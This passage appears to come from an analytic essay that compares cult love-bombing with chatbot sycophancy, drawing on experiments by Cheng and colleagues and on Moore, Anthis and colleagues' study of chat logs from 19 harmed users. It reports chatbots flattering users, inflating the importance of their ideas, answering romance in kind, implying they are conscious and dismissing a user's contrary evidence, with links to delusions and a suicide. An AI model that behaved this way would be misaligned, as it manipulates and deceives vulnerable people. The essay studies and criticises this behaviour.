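| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

When people discussed their own conflicts, their willingness to repair them fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and their likelihood of returning to the chatbot rose by about 0.6 points. These effects are modest, but they followed a single conversation and held for people with different personalities and attitudes to AI.

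The comparison may exaggerate the effect of flattery because the other chatbot was critical, not neutral. Suppose people would rate their willingness to make up at 4.5 without consulting a chatbot. A gap of half a point could mean that the sycophantic chatbot lowered the rating to 4.0, that the critical one raised it to 5.0, or that both had an effect. Similarly, people may have preferred to return to the sycophantic chatbot because the other had just told them they had behaved badly.

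The participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later called the friend or returned to the chatbot. Some of them may not have owed an apology. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the second experiment, such as excluding someone or getting involved in another person's business, and heard only one side of each.

Attachment probably had little to do with the results. Participants could hardly have become attached to a chatbot in eight exchanges, and those in the first experiment read only one answer. That experiment also varied whether the answers sounded like a close friend or a machine. Agreement changed people's view of the quarrel, but the friendly style affected only how they saw the chatbot. It made no difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

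At a Unification Church camp, affection came first and influence later, after the guest had stayed to listen. A sycophantic chatbot can influence someone's intentions in the first conversation, because it only has to support what they already think. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view significantly less often, which may explain why people became less willing to repair the conflict.

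### The chat logs of 19 people

Experiments can't let participants come to serious harm, but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied people who said chatbots had already harmed them in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The Stanford-led team obtained the logs of 19 users, some through a public survey and others through a support group or journalists. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages.

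That was too much for people to read closely, so the researchers had one of Google's Gemini models look for 28 features in the messages. When they checked a sample, they agreed with about two-thirds of the labels it applied. The figures below are therefore approximate and may well be too high.

Moore and colleagues classify more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another. Their broad definition includes summaries of what the user had just said, which made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages and which any good listener might offer. But flattery in the stricter sense was also common. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by describing an idea as the kind of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP".

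In about 3.6%, some of which may overlap with these, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user. Unlike love-bombers, who can surround a recruit with admirers, a chatbot can only tell the user that they exist.

The researchers also estimated how much longer a conversation continued after each kind of message, allowing for how far through the conversation the message came. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot implied that it was conscious, the rest was more than 50% longer. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was conscious.

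Either of two things could produce these figures even if the chatbot's romantic replies had no effect on how long anyone stayed. A user who has fallen in love is likely both to say so and to stay up late talking, whatever the chatbot replies. And someone who sits down to an evening of romantic role-play intends from the start to write a lot of messages, while someone who wants a spelling checked does not.

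A different problem with the sycophancy figures is that they have no comparison group. Every participant reported harm or had a relative who did, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Chatbots also flatter many people who come to no harm. If 75% of their messages to these users are also sycophantic by this measure, the 75% found among harmed users doesn't help explain what harmed them. To check, researchers would need logs from people who used the same chatbots just as heavily without being harmed.

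The sample is also effectively smaller than 19 users, because two of them wrote or received 48% of all the messages. Most of the chats whose model is known were with GPT-4o, so the logs may not be representative of later models. But the logs were recorded at the time, so their account of what people in the worst cases said and did is free of the memory distortions that affect the accounts of former cult members.

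One user decided to notify space agencies about a way of seeing into the future. Another began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, and a third tried to found a church. Another user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. That user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Moore and colleagues say that others spent weeks in delusion, which seriously damaged their relationships and careers.

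Several also worked hard to keep the chatbot they knew, inventing rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next, or to check that it was still the same one. Another, after concluding that the chatbot might have lied, wrote to it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". A church would welcome such loyalty from its members, but in these cases there was no organisation behind it that knew how to use it.

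### Flattery that asks for no conversion

Galanti thought the Unification Church's teaching was ridiculous, so recruiting her required a large change in her beliefs. A chatbot that flatters a person by confirming his own ideas doesn't have to change his beliefs at all. This difference could be a reason to worry either less or more about chatbots than about love-bombers.

The case for worrying less is that someone who has changed nothing has not joined anything. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion* distinguishes conversion, which is mainly about beliefs, from recruitment, which is about taking part. The Unification Church wanted both, so its members had to accept that Moon had a special role in God's plan and to live and work accordingly. A million chatbot users who each become surer of their own opinions don't form a movement, because their opinions differ and can lead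 them to opposite decisions, such as leaving a husband or forgiving him.

The case for worrying more about chatbots is that people resist a demand more easily when they can see it. Galanti knew whose lectures she was hearing and could find fault with them, whereas a user whose chatbot agrees with him is given no foreign doctrine to question. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some people described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or free from bias, about as often as others described the critical one that way. Those users of the sycophantic chatbot thought they had received the outside opinion they had sought.

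Friends and relatives may also notice less. Parents can hardly miss it when a son abandons his degree to sell flowers for a man he calls the Messiah. If he only fails to apologise to his sister, they may put it down to stubbornness, which may be the real reason.

The worst cases in the chat logs complicate both arguments, because some of these users did change their beliefs drastically. One had begun by asking for career advice, and another by working on a screenplay. A man who starts with questions about physics and ends up believing that he can see the future has undergone a kind of conversion, which is likely to be obvious to anyone he tells. But instead of adopting a ready-made doctrine, he and the chatbot put one together from his own interests, as others in the study did with cosmology or mysticism.

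According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Lofland later urged students of conversion to look at "how people go about converting themselves", and many sociologists of religion now see recruits as active seekers who weigh up what a group offers. These users were active in the sense that they supplied much of the content, but they fit the rest of the description badly, because a seeker who weighs up alternatives needs somebody to tell him when he is wrong. One of the 19 users tried to check the chatbot's claims about being conscious by showing it articles and reports from personal contacts that contradicted them, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence.

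Flattery is almost certainly weaker than love-bombing as a means of recruitment, at least when it comes from a general assistant that isn't recruiting for anything. Whether it is harder to notice depends on what it leads people to do. There is good evidence that it leads to small misjudgements about a quarrel, but only weak evidence that it leads the rare user to found a church.

### Which of the five stages have a counterpart

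The table compares Lofland's stages with what happens to somebody who becomes attached to a chatbot.

| Stage | Unification Church | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up | A member approaches a stranger | Mostly missing: the user opens the app, often for practical help |
| Hooking | Attention at a dinner leads to an invitation | Close: agreement makes people more inclined to return |
| Encapsulating | Members fill the newcomer's time and keep outsiders away | Partial: long hours and one-sided advice, but outsiders remain within reach |
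| Loving | The group's affection makes the newcomer want to belong | Close in words and feelings, but with one chatbot and no group |
| Committing | The newcomer gives up other plans to work for the church | Mostly missing: continued use and perhaps a subscription |

Cult recruitment and chatbot flattery are most alike in the hooking and loving stages, where affection matters most. This explains why recruits and users describe how the relationship began and how it felt in such similar ways. Their accounts diverge once the recruit has to give something up.

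Encapsulation is the stage where a chatbot could come closest to a cult without anyone intending it. A user can close the app and ring a friend, which a guest at a mountain camp could not easily do. But if he spends ten hours a day with a chatbot that takes his side in every quarrel, he may stop wanting to. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who rely on sycophantic chatbots may come to confide in them instead of friends. They didn't test this, but their findings make it plausible, because people who don't repair a quarrel have one fewer person to turn to and are more inclined to go back to the chatbot.

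The largest difference is that cult recruitment aims at a decision to commit. In Lofland's sequence, hooking and loving prepare the recruit for that decision, and once he has made it, he is useful to the church for years. A chatbot user can stay hooked and feel loved indefinitely without making any such decision, and continued use may be all the company wants from him. A companion app that sells intimacy by subscription is closer to the church because it makes money from affection, but its user pays to continue the relationship and need not give up his career or bring in his friends.

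Some users commit themselves anyway. James bought a computer, hoping to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. In the Stanford-led study, a user who had come to see the chatbot as a captive promised it, "I'm going to stop paying the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here." If the promise was serious, this user's attachment would have cost the company a subscription, whereas Underwood's attachment to the church's members brought the church money.
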